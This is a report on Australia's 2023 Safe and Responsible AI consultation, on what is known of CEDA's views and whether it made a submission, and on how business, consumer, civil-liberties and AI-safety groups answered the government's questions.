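# CEDA and the 2023 Safe and Responsible AI in Australia consultation

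## What the 2023 consultation asked, and what is known of CEDA's submission

The Safe and Responsible AI in Australia consultation was a public inquiry into how Australia should govern artificial intelligence (AI). The Department of Industry, Science and Resources ran it between June and August 2023. Australia had no AI-specific law at the time, and the department wanted to know whether existing laws left gaps, what should fill them, and whether any new rules should be binding or voluntary.

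The Committee for Economic Development of Australia (CEDA) is a think tank, founded in 1960, that publishes economic research, runs conferences and argues for policy changes. Its income comes mainly from membership fees, event sponsorship and ticket sales. According to its impact report for 2022-23, CEDA had 557 member organisations and a network of more than 2,500 people whom it calls trustees. A year later it had 502 member organisations. In 2022-23 the councils that advise CEDA in each state included people from BHP, the Commonwealth Bank, the charity Anglicare WA, several universities, the federal Treasury and Microsoft. CEDA's network therefore included companies that sell AI, organisations that buy it and parts of the government that might regulate it. A separate committee of economists, researchers and policy experts approves CEDA's research.

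### Dates, numbers and scope

Ed Husic, then minister for industry and science, announced two papers on 1 June 2023 in a ministerial release, *Safe and responsible AI*. One was the department's discussion paper. The other was a report on generative AI, which produces text or images, that Husic had commissioned from the National Science and Technology Council. Responses to the discussion paper were due by 26 July, but the deadline later moved to 4 August, according to the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024). Submissions were online by 22 September, according to the Copyright Agency's *Submissions on Safe and Responsible AI available online* (2023).

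Bartlett's *AI regulation in Australia*, a review for the consulting firm Deloitte, counts 510 submissions, 447 of them published. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Published responses* page also gives a total of 510, but its text says 448 were published and its counter shows 447, which leaves 62 or 63 unpublished. Bartlett puts the share from individuals at over 25%, while the government's figure for people writing in a personal capacity is about 20%.

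The department's paper defined "governance" to include standards, principles and business practices as well as regulation. Its definition of "AI" ranged from simple rule-based algorithms to neural networks, and *Mind the Gap*, a guide to the paper by the law firm Cornwalls, notes that the paper also covered automated decision-making that used no AI. According to the Australian Government's abstract, the paper excluded national security, intellectual property, purely military uses, and the effects of AI on jobs and skills. The last exclusion matters here because jobs and skills are among the subjects CEDA most often writes to government about.

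### Existing Australian law

The department started from the view that Australian law already applied to AI in many settings. Mellis and Thomas (2023), in *An AI balancing act*, divide the laws the paper lists into two groups. General laws apply to AI whenever a use falls within their subject. For example, the Privacy Act 1988 governs personal information that a developer uses to build a system, and the Australian Consumer Law covers AI as a consumer product. Sector-specific laws apply within one industry. For example, the Therapeutic Goods Act 1989 applies to software that works as a medical device.

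Some of this law was already changing. A review of the Privacy Act had proposed that organisations state in their privacy policies whether they use personal information in automated decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect. The discussion paper also mentioned possible new powers over online misinformation for the Australian Communications and Media Authority, the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator. Sidley's *Australian Government Commences Public Consultation on National Regulatory Framework* (2023) adds that the consumer law might cover algorithmic decisions that mislead people.

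In addition to these laws, Australia had the AI Ethics Framework of November 2019, a voluntary set of eight principles for designing and using AI. King & Wood Mallesons' *Have your say on the regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Australia* compares it unfavourably with American guidance, which was also voluntary but gave organisations detailed methods for managing risk rather than aspirations. New South Wales had gone further for its own agencies, with an assurance framework to help them identify and manage the risks of AI systems.

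### The models abroad

The paper surveyed other countries' approaches, which differed sharply in mid-2023. The European Union was drafting a single law, the AI Act. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Calculated risk* (2023) describes the draft's four risk levels as minimal, limited, high and unacceptable. Minimal-risk systems would carry no mandatory duties, while unacceptable ones, such as social scoring by governments, would be illegal. The draft identified high-risk AI mainly by listing uses, including critical infrastructure, medical devices, recruitment and law enforcement. The European Parliament was due to vote on its version that June, so the Act was still a proposal throughout the Australian consultation.

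Britain had chosen almost the opposite course. In a white paper, its government proposed that existing regulators apply five common principles within their own fields, without a law specific to AI. Companies could test new systems in "sandboxes", where a regulator relaxes the usual rules during the test.

The United States relied largely on voluntary guidance at the federal level, chiefly the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework. A proposal put to the Senate in April 2023 would have required independent experts to test AI products before release and make the results available to users. Canada had a risk-based directive on automated decisions that bound most government agencies but not private companies.

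These differences mattered to Australia, which *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* called a "relatively small open economy". The country buys much of its technology from abroad and sells into larger markets, so rules that differed from those of its trading partners could raise costs for local firms and discourage foreign ones from offering their products there. This is a reason to align with other countries' rules, but it is not a basis for choosing which to follow when they disagree.

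### The draft risk levels

An attachment to the discussion paper contained a possible framework that would tie an organisation's duties to the harm its use of AI could do. Summaries by Sidley, King & Wood Mallesons and Corrs Chambers Westgarth together outline the framework.

| Level | Impact of the use | Main duties | Examples in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor: limited, reversible or brief | Basic self-assessment, a general explanation, user training, internal monitoring | Spam filters; chess programs; chatbots that direct consumers to service options |
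| Medium | High: ongoing and difficult to reverse | Comprehensive self-assessment, plain-language notices, meaningful points of human involvement, recurring training, frequent monitoring | Preliminary credit checks on business borrowers; generative AI that assesses students or teachers; chatbots that direct citizens to emergency services |
| High | Very high: systemic, irreversible or perpetual | Impact assessment that outside experts review, published explanations of the system, external audits | Surgical robots; self-driving cars |

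Similar software, such as chatbots, can appear at more than one level. Suppose a telephone company uses a chatbot to send customers to the right department. A wrong answer wastes a few minutes and the customer can try again, so the impact is brief and reversible. The company would assess the risk itself, train the people who use the system and keep internal records.

If a public agency uses a similar chatbot to direct people to essential or emergency services, the use moves to medium risk, because someone who reaches the wrong service, or reaches the right one late, may suffer harm that is hard to undo. The agency would need to do a fuller assessment, give the people affected a plain notice, and involve a human at points in the process. It would also have to repeat its training and check the system more often.

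Sidley places a chatbot at a higher risk level than the paper did, using its own example of a medical chatbot that follows existing processes for vulnerable people and discriminates against them as a result. If the harm were systemic or irreversible, the operator would have to submit its assessment to outside review, publish an explanation of the system, and undergo external audits.

Two law firms describe the draft as following the EU's. Both drafts used graded duties, but they differed in ways that would matter to a company. The Australian draft sorted uses by how severe and how reversible the harm would be, which is flexible but leaves room for argument over particular cases. The EU's draft listed uses, which is clearer for those on the list but may miss a dangerous use that nobody thought to include. The Australian draft also had no prohibited level, though the department asked about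 bans in a separate question.

Corrs Chambers Westgarth also found practical problems with the duties. Human sign-off could be unworkable for a system that makes very large numbers of decisions, as the paper acknowledged. Notices would go to people whom AI might "materially affect", but that term had not yet been defined, so the scope of the duty was unclear. The firm also doubted whether developers could explain the decisions of more advanced systems, even if the law required it.

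### Support for the approach, and whether to make it binding

The last seven of the paper's 20 questions concerned the risk-based approach. Corrs Chambers Westgarth took that as a sign that the government would probably adopt one, though it had not committed to doing so. Question 14 asked whether respondents supported a risk-based approach to AI's potential risks and, if not, whether they knew a better one. Question 20 asked whether such an approach should be voluntary or self-regulatory, or mandated by regulation. It also asked whether the approach should cover public bodies, private ones or both, and the developers of AI systems, the organisations that deploy them, or both.

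Respondents could give the same answer to question 14 and different answers to question 20. A business group could welcome graded duties as a guide to good practice but oppose penalties for ignoring them, while a consumer group could support the same duties only if a regulator enforced them. The interim response later reported consensus on the approach and mixed views on how to carry it out. A general statement in favour of "responsible AI", from CEDA or anyone else, therefore does not answer question 20, the more contentious of the two.

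General-purpose models complicated the choice between developers and deployers. All the chatbots described above could run on one large language model, built by a company that knows little about where its customers will use it, so the model has no single level of risk. Question 19 asked how a risk-based approach might apply to such systems, and Corrs Chambers Westgarth warned that duties on every organisation using the same model could overlap or conflict.

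### The record on a CEDA submission

It is not known whether CEDA answered any of these questions. Searches found no copy of a CEDA submission and no page confirming that it lodged one.

Neither of CEDA's annual impact reports for 2022-23 and 2023-24 mentions a submission on AI. The consultation fell across both years because Australia's financial year ends on 30 June. The 2022-23 report mentions submissions to the government's Migration Review and to Senate inquiries into poverty and the rental crisis, as well as a five-part submission to the government's Employment White Paper. The 2023-24 report mentions the rental submission again, along with submissions on migration.

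This omission is some evidence that CEDA made no submission. Both reports proudly describe its AI work, including a programme that began in 2020, a partnership with the government-funded National AI Centre, and a sold-out summit in December 2023. The later report also mentions a "brief submission" on renting, so one on AI would have been an obvious thing to include. The earlier report was finished late enough to mention an AI submission, since it describes Jacinta Allan as premier of Victoria, a post she took in late September 2023, almost two months after the consultation closed.

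But the evidence is weak, because an impact report presents selected highlights to members and sponsors, and CEDA doesn't have to list every document it sends to government. Its chief executive, Melinda Cilento, writes in the 2023-24 report that CEDA had been "active behind the scenes", advising government and industry on subjects that included technology. Cilento also sat on the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Think Tank. CEDA could have given its views in either of those ways without a formal submission, or made one of the 60 or so submissions that the department did not publish.

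CEDA's *AI principles to practice* names Google and IBM as founding partners of its technology programme, and Bartlett lists Google among the AI companies that told the department they preferred sector-by-sector regulation. However, a partner's submission is not evidence of what CEDA itself told the department. The department's list of published respondents would show whether CEDA made a public submission, but could not rule out a private one.

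## CEDA's published views on governing and adopting AI

Another search for a CEDA submission found only other organisations' texts, so the evidence for CEDA's views comes from what it published under its own name. The fullest statement is *AI principles to practice*, which CEDA had released by 15 September 2022. This was before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and more than eight months before the consultation opened. CEDA defined AI as a collection of technologies that included machine learning, virtual assistants and video analytics, and did not mention generative AI.

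Google and IBM supported the report. An IBM researcher helped introduce the workshops behind it, and some of its evidence came from IBM's surveys. CEDA took responsibility for the conclusions, but both companies sell AI and stood to gain if more organisations adopted it.

### Why organisations struggled with ethics principles

By 2019 governments and companies in many Western countries had adopted ethical principles for AI, as Australia did in its AI Ethics Framework. At a CEDA forum in 2020, speakers still complained of poor practice. CEDA therefore held workshops with its members in late 2021 and early 2022 to find out how far they had applied such principles. Portable, a design firm and CEDA member, ran the sessions, which combined discussion with polls.

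Participants found it easy to agree on a principle such as fairness but hard to apply it. Many of their organisations had no tools for working out what fairness meant in everyday business decisions or how to weigh it against other aims. They also struggled to explain complex systems in plain language and to decide how much to disclose. Organisations that bought AI had trouble judging whether their suppliers had acted responsibly.

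Technology and data teams were usually responsible for AI, and they might know little about customers' concerns. A third of those polled thought that business leaders in their organisation misunderstood responsible AI practices, and a quarter thought the same of their risk and compliance teams. Several participants said that all staff had to take privacy training, but training on AI was voluntary or only for technical staff.

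Less experienced organisations tended to accept or reject AI by default. Some adopted it quickly to keep up with competitors and played down the risks, while others tried to avoid every risk and overlooked the benefits. CEDA criticised both approaches. It found that more experienced organisations weighed benefits and harms case by case and linked those decisions to their existing risk management.

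In one poll, about 88% of respondents expected trust and consumer confidence in AI to be a high or very high priority in future, but only 12% said it was a priority now. CEDA suggested that commercial pressure and a lack of skilled staff might explain the gap, and warned that organisations would find it hard to add good practices later.

These polls are weak evidence about Australian business as a whole. CEDA did not present them as statistically representative, and noted that organisations willing to attend were probably more interested in responsible AI than most. That bias would make the problems look smaller than they were.

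A larger survey found a similar gap between principles and practice. According to Gradient Institute's *New guidance to help businesses implement responsible AI*, 82% of businesses in the Australian Responsible AI Index believed they practised responsible AI, but less than 24% had concrete measures. The institute, which researches responsible AI, co-produced the 2021 index and helped introduce CEDA's workshops, so the survey isn't a fully independent check.

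### The argument from governance to productivity

CEDA's central argument is that good governance of AI creates a "virtuous cycle" in which trust leads to wider adoption, which raises productivity and economic growth. An organisation that sets clear values, roles and accountabilities for its use of AI earns the trust of employees, customers, investors and the public, who are then more willing to support that use. Good governance also helps adoption directly, because a well-run organisation is more likely to expand its use of AI successfully.

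For example, a bank might explain how its AI assesses loans and let applicants challenge a decision. If customers then accept the system, the bank can use it more widely and process loans at lower cost. Each step is plausible, but the sources CEDA lists support some steps better than others.

The evidence that governance earns trust is limited. In a 2019 survey by the software company Pega, 68% of respondents trusted a human more than AI to decide on bank loans. IBM found in 2021 that 40% of consumers trusted companies to be responsible with new technology. These figures show that trust was low, but they don't show that better governance would raise it.

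IBM's figures fit CEDA's view that principles earn trust only when organisations carry them out, and may damage trust when they don't. Consumer trust barely improved between 2018 and 2021, even though the share of executives who ranked AI ethics as important rose from under 50% to nearly 75%. Fewer than 20% of executives strongly agreed that their actions matched their principles. A stronger test would compare trust in organisations that had carried out their principles with trust in those that hadn't.

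CEDA cited three findings on the business benefits of good governance:

- Accenture found that companies that expanded AI successfully implemented responsible AI at 1.7 times the rate of others. Well-funded companies may simply do both things better.
- Cisco found that each US$1 spent on data privacy brought US$2.70 in benefits, but this concerned privacy measures rather than the governance of AI.
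- The Economist Intelligence Unit found that 80% of business respondents thought ethical AI critical for attracting and keeping staff, which is a measure of opinion.

None of these shows that public trust leads organisations to adopt more AI. CEDA's polls suggest that adoption can go ahead without much attention to trust, at least for a while. About 77% of participants described their organisation's adoption as developing or mature, but only 12% listed trust among its current priorities. CEDA responded that public support could collapse later, and that one organisation's failure could harm a whole industry. That may be right, but CEDA cited no data on how often this happens.

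CEDA relied on forecasts for the last step, from adoption to productivity. Accenture projected in 2017 that AI could raise labour productivity in 12 developed economies by up to 40% by 2035. AlphaBeta, an economics consultancy, estimated in 2018 that better use of digital technology would be worth $315 billion to Australia by 2028, but that figure covered much more than AI.

CEDA's AI web page later cited a Productivity Commission estimate that AI could raise multifactor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) by 2.3% over a decade. This gain is far smaller than Accenture's, though the two use different measures. CEDA's *2026 State of the Nation* (2026) reports that around 80% of Australian businesses said AI had had no effect on their productivity. Adoption alone had not yet produced gains for most businesses, though they may still come as firms learn to use AI well.

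### Work with the National AI Centre

CEDA continued this work with the National AI Centre while the consultation was under way. Fifty members attended their joint workshops in 2023, according to CEDA (2024), and the discussions shaped the programme of the summit that December.

CEDA's *AI Leadership Summit 2023* (2023) lists Helen Wilson, a deputy secretary of the department that had run the consultation, among the speakers. CEDA (2023) listed regulation among the topics on its highlights page but gave no view of its own there. The page quoted Cathy Li of the World Economic Forum, who wanted AI guidelines to evolve continually. Li and the Productivity Commission, which gave a speech at the summit, were expressing their own views rather than CEDA's. The page also directed readers to *AI principles to practice*, so CEDA was still promoting that 2022 report four months after the consultation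 closed.

The partners held a larger summit in October 2024. Staff from the Human Technology Institute, a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, led a workshop there on how employers could involve workers in adopting AI (UTS, 2024).

CEDA's *2025 Communities of Best Practice* advertised a new group where members could discuss AI in four to six online forums a year, using resources such as the National AI Centre's Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which gave organisations detailed guidance. The group doesn't show whether CEDA preferred voluntary standards or binding rules, because an organisation that teaches its members to follow a voluntary standard may also want binding rules.

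CEDA also claims to have "directly shaped" Australia's national AI guidance. Its evidence is that the centre launched new guidance at CEDA's 2025 summit, but hosting a launch doesn't show that CEDA influenced the guidance's content.

### Risk-based regulation

In 2022 CEDA called for organisations to use structured processes to assess the benefits and harms of AI consistently. This was advice to managers about their own decisions, and an organisation could follow it under almost any law.

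The 2022 report comes closest to the department's later proposal in a poll that asked participants what help they wanted from regulators and experts. The most popular choices included standard risk assessments, toolkits developed by government, and "lists of high risk and prohibited AI applications". Such lists resemble the EU's draft Act more than the Australian paper's draft risk levels. These were participants' preferences, and CEDA did not adopt them as recommendations.

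In *2026 State of the Nation*, CEDA asked governments to reduce regulation whose compliance costs are out of proportion to risk, and to take "light-touch, adaptive approaches" to rapidly emerging sectors and new companies. It was discussing regulation in general, but applied to AI, these ideas would suggest few duties for low-risk uses. CEDA does not say in any of these publications whether it supported the department's three levels, where it would draw the lines between them, or whether the duties should fall on developers or deployers.

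### EU-style rules or voluntary ones

In *AI principles to practice*, CEDA described ethical principles as an important starting point and argued that organisations needed to implement them and report openly on the results. The next steps were mostly for CEDA itself: promote the benefits of responsible AI, publish case studies, and set up a forum where members could learn from each other. CEDA also offered to share policy lessons with government, without saying what they were. The paper makes no recommendation for or against an AI law. It doesn't mention the EU's draft Act, although the European Commission had published it in April 2021.

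Workshop participants reported that privacy and cyber security, both already subject to regulation and public scrutiny, received the most attention in their organisations. They were also more confident about what regulators expected in those areas and what would happen if they failed to comply. A supporter of binding rules could cite this as evidence that law focuses managers' attention, but CEDA did not draw that conclusion, and the workshops could not separate the effect of law from that of public scrutiny.

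CEDA's later statements also don't make clear whether it supports AI-specific law. CEDA (2025) made recommendations on AI to the federal government's Economic Reform Roundtable but did not address AI-specific law. On its AI page, CEDA writes that Australia needs "a considered approach to regulation", which supporters of the EU model and supporters of voluntary standards could both accept.

*2026 State of the Nation* is more critical of regulation. According to CEDA, regulatory restrictions directly affecting Australian industries increased by 39% between 2003 and 2025. Over roughly the same period, the share of businesses that were new fell from 15.1% to 10.7%, which CEDA wrote was "not a coincidence". The timing alone doesn't show that regulation caused the fall. The complaint also concerns regulation across the whole economy, so the 39% figure isn't evidence that AI regulation has grown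 or that CEDA opposes it.

### Economic adoption

CEDA has wanted Australian organisations to use more AI since at least 2022, when it said Australia was behind in an AI race. According to its report, private investment in AI in the United States was about 42 times Australia's in 2021. CEDA argued then that adoption would keep lagging unless organisations improved their governance.

In its 2025 roundtable submission, CEDA argued that public officials had become too cautious about AI, partly because of robodebt, an automated scheme that had raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients. It recommended piloting AI to help regulators make faster and better decisions, especially where delays held up housing, energy and climate projects. It also wanted departments to consider data and AI when designing a policy, rather than when carrying it out.

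CEDA's *Approved* (2026) developed this idea for environmental approvals. Build Australia's *AI could help unlock $278B construction bottleneck, CEDA finds* (2026) reported its release that May. CEDA described a trial in which three English councils used AI to sort and summarise public comments, which improved processing time by 66%. In a South African test on 20 real cases, a language model had 78% success in identifying the relevant legal triggers for an assessment, but did worse on large developments with overlapping requirements. These results support using AI for specific tasks with human checks, but they come from small trials and don't show that AI would produce a gain for the economy.

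CEDA produced that report in partnership with TechnologyOne, an Australian company that sells software to governments. In it, CEDA argued for developing AI tools within Australia, which would suit TechnologyOne. The reasons CEDA gave were that systems trained abroad can misjudge local ecology and that some regulators may not buy tools that store data overseas.

By 2026 CEDA was putting more emphasis on the drawbacks of caution. In *2026 State of the Nation*, it called for faster adoption in health and care, environmental approvals and business compliance, and warned against policy that would "caution it to death". CEDA had already criticised organisations that refused AI by default in the 2022 report, so this was a change of emphasis rather than a reversal. In 2026 it also warned that entry-level and routine jobs were the most exposed, and asked for help with skills and for the gains to be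 widely shared. It did not estimate how much any particular AI regulation would slow adoption.

### Innovation against safeguards

CEDA's 2022 report treated safeguards as a support for innovation because it expected good governance to make adoption easier. Its workshops showed that the two could also compete for time. One participant said their organisation had put early discussions of AI governance on hold because of other corporate activity. CEDA thought this short-sighted, but a company that expects to lose customers if it delays adopting AI may still choose to put governance off.

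*Approved* gives the most detailed account of how CEDA would handle the conflict. CEDA acknowledged that poorly implemented AI could do serious harm in government, but argued that delay had drawbacks too and that existing systems made mistakes. It proposed that an agency first map its approval process to find which delays technology could fix. The agency would then test a tool on one limited task, with a defined group of users and measures of success agreed in advance. If the tool proved accurate, secure and useful, the agency would expand it. If not, it should be willing to stop and redesign the tool.

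CEDA considered AI well suited to data entry and other structured, repetitive work, but it wanted humans to remain accountable for judgements about cultural heritage because these depend on values and local knowledge. It suggested regulatory sandboxes for trialling tools that the public or developers would use.

These safeguards are for a government agency that has chosen to use AI and can stop when a trial goes badly. A private company may have less reason to stop if it profits from a system that harms other people. CEDA's publications from 2022 to 2026 do not set out when the law should forbid such a system, or what penalty the company should face.

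## Where business and civil society disagreed

Other organisations gave the department direct answers to many questions that CEDA's publications leave open. Business groups generally preferred existing law and voluntary measures, while consumer and digital rights groups wanted binding duties. But neither side was united. The body that administers .au domain names wanted to ban some uses of AI, and a civil liberties group doubted that Australia needed an AI-specific law at all.

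### Existing law and light duties

The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry's *Response to the ‘Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Australia’* (2023) argues for starting with voluntary measures. The chamber, which represents 430 local chambers and more than 70 national industry associations, wrote that nobody yet fully understood AI's risks or benefits, so an early law could burden businesses and leave Australia out of step with other countries. Its members had raised no specific concerns about existing regulation beyond matters the government was already reviewing or had recently reviewed.

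The chamber supported voluntary technical standards, public education and a regulatory sandbox, and was willing to explore a voluntary register of AI systems. It opposed certification, accreditation, new AI laws and prohibitions "at this stage", but would accept "guardrails" where risks were clear and consultation with industry supported them.

Communications Alliance (2023), the telecommunications industry's main body, proposed that the government check existing law before making new law. It would check whether existing law divides responsibility properly between developers and deployers, whether it prevents or limits unlawful uses, and whether people affected by an AI decision can get an explanation and challenge it. The government would then try to fill any gaps with existing legal concepts. The alliance also objected to banning conduct only when AI is involved. The EU's draft Act prohibited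 harmful "subliminal techniques" in AI systems, but gambling advertisements might use similar techniques without AI.

The Business Council of Australia, which represents large companies, argued in *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (2023) that the main problem was that businesses and regulators did not understand how existing laws applied to AI. It wanted regulators to urgently write guidance with experts from business and universities. If the government went further, the council said, it should begin by encouraging organisations to disclose how they govern their own AI, an idea the council took from modern slavery reporting.

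Industry bodies also disagreed with each other about bans. The domain-name administrator auDA's *Submission to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources* asked for a "non-regulatory" approach but also for bans on uses that pose unacceptable risks, citing the EU's draft ban on real-time biometric identification in public places. Since a ban is a form of regulation, auDA was in effect proposing light treatment for most uses and bans for the worst. It argued that bans would protect people's rights and their trust in AI, and that organisations would be less exposed to cyberattacks if they held less sensitive data.

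The Australian Retailers Association opposed bans. It wanted companies to test high-risk systems in isolation until they proved safe, partly because Australia would need to understand such systems to counter AI-assisted scams. But it would require more of companies than the chamber would. High-risk systems would have to explain their decisions in terms people could understand, and organisations would have to assess the systems' impact. The association's main examples for the explanation requirement were healthcare and finance, so much of the burden would fall outside retail. It preferred voluntary codes for lower-risk uses.

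Industry groups also disagreed about who should supply the expertise. The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry wanted existing sector regulators to take the lead, while the Australian Retailers Association supported a central policy office. Communications Alliance thought existing agencies probably lacked the necessary skills and proposed a new "AI capacity unit" that would be as independent of government as possible.

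### Binding law

In its *Submission to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (2023), the consumer group CHOICE called for a law covering AI across the whole economy. High-risk uses would face restrictions or bans, while some low-risk uses would remain subject only to existing laws. An AI Commissioner, perhaps within the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, would enforce the law.

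A property company that used a high-risk AI system to choose tenants, for example, would have to give the commissioner an assessment of the risks and its efforts to reduce them, and details would go on a public register. If the system caused significant harm, the commissioner could intervene, much as Australia's financial regulator can temporarily ban harmful credit products. The commissioner could also investigate the company and seek civil or criminal penalties. A rejected applicant could complain to a digital ombudsman without first working out whether the problem concerned privacy, human rights or consumer law.

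CHOICE surveyed 1,087 households in June 2023 and found that 71% of consumers were concerned about the use of their data in automated decisions. This concern is a reason for government to act, but it doesn't show that a new law would work better than enforcing existing ones. The Consumer Policy Research Centre's *Submission to DISR* concentrated on faster reform of consumer protections. CHOICE wanted both that reform and an AI law.

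Davis, Farthing and Santow (2023), in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, also proposed an Australian AI Act and an AI Commissioner, but gave both a smaller role. They wrote for the Human Technology Institute. Their Act would be framework legislation, which sets out definitions and powers and leaves most detailed duties to other laws and rules. It would:

- bring in reforms recommended by earlier official reviews, including changes to other Acts;
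- define key terms, such as what counts as "reasons" for a decision informed by AI;
- establish the commissioner and protect its independence;
- let the minister make rules, for example to create and update a framework that companies would use to check their AI systems.

Davis and colleagues said the Act should not try to contain every legal duty on AI. The government should use technology-neutral law wherever possible and keep AI-specific rules for problems that such law could not solve. The Act also should not copy the structure and text of the EU's draft, though Australians should have protection equivalent to that of EU citizens. Their commissioner would advise government, regulators and business, whereas CHOICE's would punish offenders. Davis and colleagues acknowledged that two of them had been responsible for an almost identical proposal from the Australian Human Rights Commission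 in 2021, so that recommendation isn't independent support for theirs.

Reset.Tech Australia's *Response to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* (2023) is mainly about who should write the rules. The group, which campaigns against digital threats to democracy, opposed both voluntary codes and co-regulation, in which industry drafts a code for a regulator to approve. It wanted regulators or legislators to draft the rules and to follow the precautionary principle, which supports acting against a serious possible harm before it is fully proven.

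Electronic Frontiers Australia (2023), a civil liberties group, agreed that duties must be binding but thought there was probably no need for technology-specific legislation. Its main example was robodebt, one of Australia's worst cases of automated harm. Robodebt used no AI, so a law limited to AI would not have covered it. The group wanted the government to enforce existing laws, strengthen the Privacy Act and create an enforceable federal human rights framework. It also wanted people to be able to take legal action themselves, because regulators lacked the resources to pursue every violation.

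The same group asked for an "unacceptable risk" category, which the department's draft lacked, to prohibit practices such as social scoring. Parliament would probably have to pass a new law for these bans, even if it did not pass an AI Act.

### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

In its submission, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (McCalman, Caetano and colleagues, 2023), the Gradient Institute identified a danger that the department's draft had overlooked. A narrow AI system does one task, so its risks come from that task. For example, a system that detects credit card fraud may wrongly block a payment, but it can't recommend a dangerous diet. A frontier model is a highly capable general-purpose model that could have abilities dangerous to the public. According to the submission, new abilities can appear unpredictably as developers use more computing power in training. Testing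 may miss a dangerous ability, which a user's prompt could later trigger.

McCalman and colleagues concluded that regulation should begin during development. Developers would have to show that a model was safe before releasing it, as drug makers do. Australia would also invest in global safety standards and press for international agreements, because a pandemic or cyberattack could cross borders. Their argument is a good reason to control development, but it also makes the proposed duty hard to meet. If testing can't rule out a dangerous ability, a developer can't fully prove that a model is safe, and a regulator would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

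Gradient Institute (2025) later made the related argument to the Productivity Commission that conventional regulation can work for some forms of AI but does not account for what makes advanced AI exceptional.

Good Ancestors, a policy group concerned with catastrophic risks, went further. Its paper *Safe and Responsible AI* asked the government to acknowledge that AI could cause a catastrophe or threaten humanity's existence. It also called for funding for safety research, an Australian AI lab to assess and build safe models, and a legal system that held people accountable for harms caused by AI.

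The group also ran workshops to help people write submissions. According to *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously* (2023), about 50 people had attended by July. Around three-quarters said they were likely to make a submission, and around 70% would have been unlikely to do so without the workshop. If everyone who said they were likely to make a submission had done so, they would account for about a third of the roughly 100 submissions the government counted from individuals. The number of submissions about catastrophic risk is therefore a poor guide to how many Australians shared the concern.

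Floreani (2023), in *Submission*, took the opposite view for Digital Rights Watch, arguing that far-future scenarios would distract from harms already happening and that hype about AI, both positive and negative, served the companies selling it. Good Ancestors had also asked for action on present harms such as misinformation and algorithmic bias, so the two groups differed mainly over priorities. These matter when a government has limited staff and money to address both present and far-future harms.

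### Whether existing laws were enough

Davis and colleagues wanted new laws, but they provided some of the best evidence for the business groups' view. They described two cases in which regulators had successfully used existing law against automated systems. In 2020 the Federal Court found that Trivago had misled customers by claiming to find them the cheapest hotel rates, when its algorithm gave significant weight to how much booking sites paid it. The court ordered Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties. In 2021 the privacy commissioner found that Clearview AI had breached privacy law by collecting Australians' biometric information from the internet without consent.

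In both cases, regulators acted after the harm had happened. CHOICE wanted a general safety duty in consumer law that would require developers and operators to address dangers before a product reached the market. It also argued that sector-specific laws could leave gaps in newer industries, such as financial technology, and that companies could design their practices to fall outside those laws.

McCalman and colleagues similarly worried that a company could avoid an AI law by modifying its software to fall outside the legal definition of AI. Both objections support general laws against harm, which are harder to avoid because they apply to any industry or technology. Such laws would include the safety duty CHOICE wanted in consumer law, but the objections give less support to the separate AI Act it also wanted.

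The lack of complaints from the chamber's members is inconclusive, because businesses are well placed to report compliance costs but less likely to notice harm to people outside the business. But new legislation would not solve the enforcement problem that Electronic Frontiers Australia described, since an underfunded regulator would also struggle to enforce an AI Act.

### Whether duties had to bind

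Reset.Tech Australia argued against voluntary rules by citing Australia's experience with digital platforms. Only eight companies had signed a voluntary code on misinformation, and Telegram, a known channel for it, was not among them. Separately, industry groups drafted online safety codes that the eSafety Commissioner initially rejected as too weak. The commissioner accepted six revised codes but rejected two and began writing replacements.

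The misinformation code is strong evidence against relying on companies to volunteer, because those that most need to improve can stay out. The safety codes are weaker evidence against co-regulation. The process was slow, but the regulator could reject poor codes and write better ones, so industry did not have the final say. Davis and colleagues accepted co-regulation, such as mandatory international standards, alongside financial penalties for unlawful uses of AI.

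Communications Alliance responded to calls for binding rules by warning that Australia could get early regulation wrong and discourage investment. It preferred the voluntary approaches of Britain and Singapore. But Reset.Tech Australia noted that Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had by May 2023 called for regulatory guardrails. His call signalled a change in attitude but did not make guardrails law. Reset.Tech also argued that clear legislation helps companies plan, while drafting their own codes takes time and skills that small firms often lack.

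The two sides also disagreed about notices that a company is using AI. CHOICE wanted consumers to know when and how AI was being used and to be able to give or withdraw consent. The Business Council of Australia expected people to ignore frequent notices, as they do with cookie notices. It added that a flawed decision is no better when a human makes it, so a notice about AI may not help anyone seeking a remedy. Communications Alliance questioned whether people would have a real choice if the only alternative was to go without the service. These are good reasons not to rely on notices, but they could also support stricter requirements for the AI systems themselves.

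### How closely to follow the EU

Almost every group wanted Australia to align with other countries, but they had different countries in mind. The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry favoured the OECD's non-binding AI principles, and the Business Council of Australia wanted consistency within the Asia-Pacific. Electronic Frontiers Australia wanted Australian law to match the EU's AI Act and its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Groups that called for alignment could therefore want either voluntary or binding rules.

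The Business Council of Australia objected that the EU's AI Act was unfinished, duplicated other European laws and reflected European priorities. It also argued that the GDPR had reduced innovation, competition and jobs, especially among smaller firms, for little lasting benefit. The GDPR is a privacy law, however, so its record is only indirect evidence about an AI law. Communications Alliance criticised the AI Act itself, arguing that the EU had already needed to amend its draft to cover large language models, which suggested that laws about particular technologies date quickly.

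CHOICE, by contrast, considered the EU's framework the most advanced risk-based model under consideration. Davis and colleagues proposed a middle position, in which Australia would match the EU's level of protection without copying its text. Australian companies selling AI products in the EU would have to meet some of its rules anyway, and future trade agreements would probably require equal protection.

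The institute's earlier model law for facial recognition shows how an Australian version might work. Developers and operators would assess each use, and high-risk uses would be illegal unless an exception applied. A regulator might, for example, allow a tool that helped blind people read the emotions of those around them. This approach answers the objection to copying European law, but someone would still have to judge whether differently written rules gave equivalent protection.

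### Whether risk levels were the right tool

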